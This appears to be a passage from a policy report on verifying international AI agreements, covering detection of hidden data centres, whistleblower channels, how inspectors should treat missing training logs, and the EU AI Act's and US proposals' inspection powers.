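Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of an agreement most likely to fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of a common type, but may miss smaller ones. They cite a count of 20.2 million chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to a company. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, which leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions with no known owner.

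*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide data centres underwater. It is unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train leading models. Few companies have built them, as Baker and colleagues point out, so a state would have to rely on outsiders who might reveal the project.

An agreement can reduce the problem by banning undeclared sites with more than a set number of chips. Inspectors would then need to find only the chips, not the logs. Requiring access within 24 hours and monitoring what leaves the site in the meantime could be enough for that, but inspectors would still have to learn where to look.

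People may be the best source of information on hidden sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. Baker and colleagues would add regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government could not quietly cut off anyone who wanted to talk. Employees would still remember a training run after its records were deleted, although fear might keep them silent.

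### When records are missing

An operator that expects no penalty for missing records has a strong incentive to get rid of them. Inspectors can presume guilt when an operator refuses to cooperate, because refusal is deliberate, but records can also go missing by accident. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, or about 48 a day at a site with 100,000 chips. Most of these failures would destroy no records, but some would, so an inspectorate that treated each loss as proof of cheating would soon accuse honest operators.

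Under a fairer rule, inspectors would assume that the operator used any unexplained chip-hours for the forbidden purpose, then check whether there were enough to hide a forbidden run. If one rack of 72 chips loses its log for a week, about 12,000 chip-hours are unexplained. Inspectors can ignore that many if the limit is 50 million. If the whole site loses its logs for three weeks, 50.4 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is enough to hide a forbidden run. The operator may still be innocent, but it can no longer show that it stayed within the limit.

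The pattern of missing records can also help inspectors distinguish deliberate deletion from accidental loss. Failing disks lose records more or less at random, whereas a person deleting evidence is likely to remove everything about one project, perhaps an hour after inspectors have asked to visit. Operators can also make accidental losses rare by keeping copies of their records in two separate buildings. If unrelated faults destroy 1 per cent of the records in each building, both copies are lost for only one record in 10,000.

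Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages. The inspectorate would first ask for an explanation, and could then check more chips and interview more staff at the site. If the evidence was still unclear, it could demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, a temporary shutdown of some clusters, or a partial penalty. These steps would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that the Iran deal's main penalty created.

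An agreement should also make it an offence to fail to keep the required records, whatever was in them. The European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances for an offence of this kind, but a developer hiding a forbidden model would be willing to pay a fine that small. The penalty for deliberate deletion has to be at least as severe as the penalty for the violation it might conceal, while an operator that promptly reports a failed disk should face little or no penalty.

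To be fair to operators, the duty must be specific from the beginning, which it was not for the remains of Iraq's special warheads. An AI agreement would need to specify which records operators must keep, for how long, and what to do when one is lost. The required period could be much shorter for users' conversations than for scheduler logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that sensitive data might need to be kept for only days if checks find nothing wrong.

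### What the law allows now

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

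Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the Commission demand information and get access to a model, including its source code. They do not let officials enter a data centre unannounced, although the Commission's competition inspectors can enter a company's offices that way. The Act also requires developers to write and keep up-to-date technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, but this does not oblige them to preserve the scheduler logs and checkpoints that could show whether the documentation was true. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches had all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them.

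In the United States, a court can order a company to preserve records, as one did with OpenAI, but only after someone brings a case. Congress has not passed a law putting inspectors in AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

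Evaluators who already worked in a building would not need a right of surprise entry to it. A law would still have to require the company to preserve evidence, because the evaluators' presence alone would not. Developers often train models in data centres far from their offices, sometimes on chips that belong to another company, so evaluators based at headquarters would also need a right to enter those data centres without warning.
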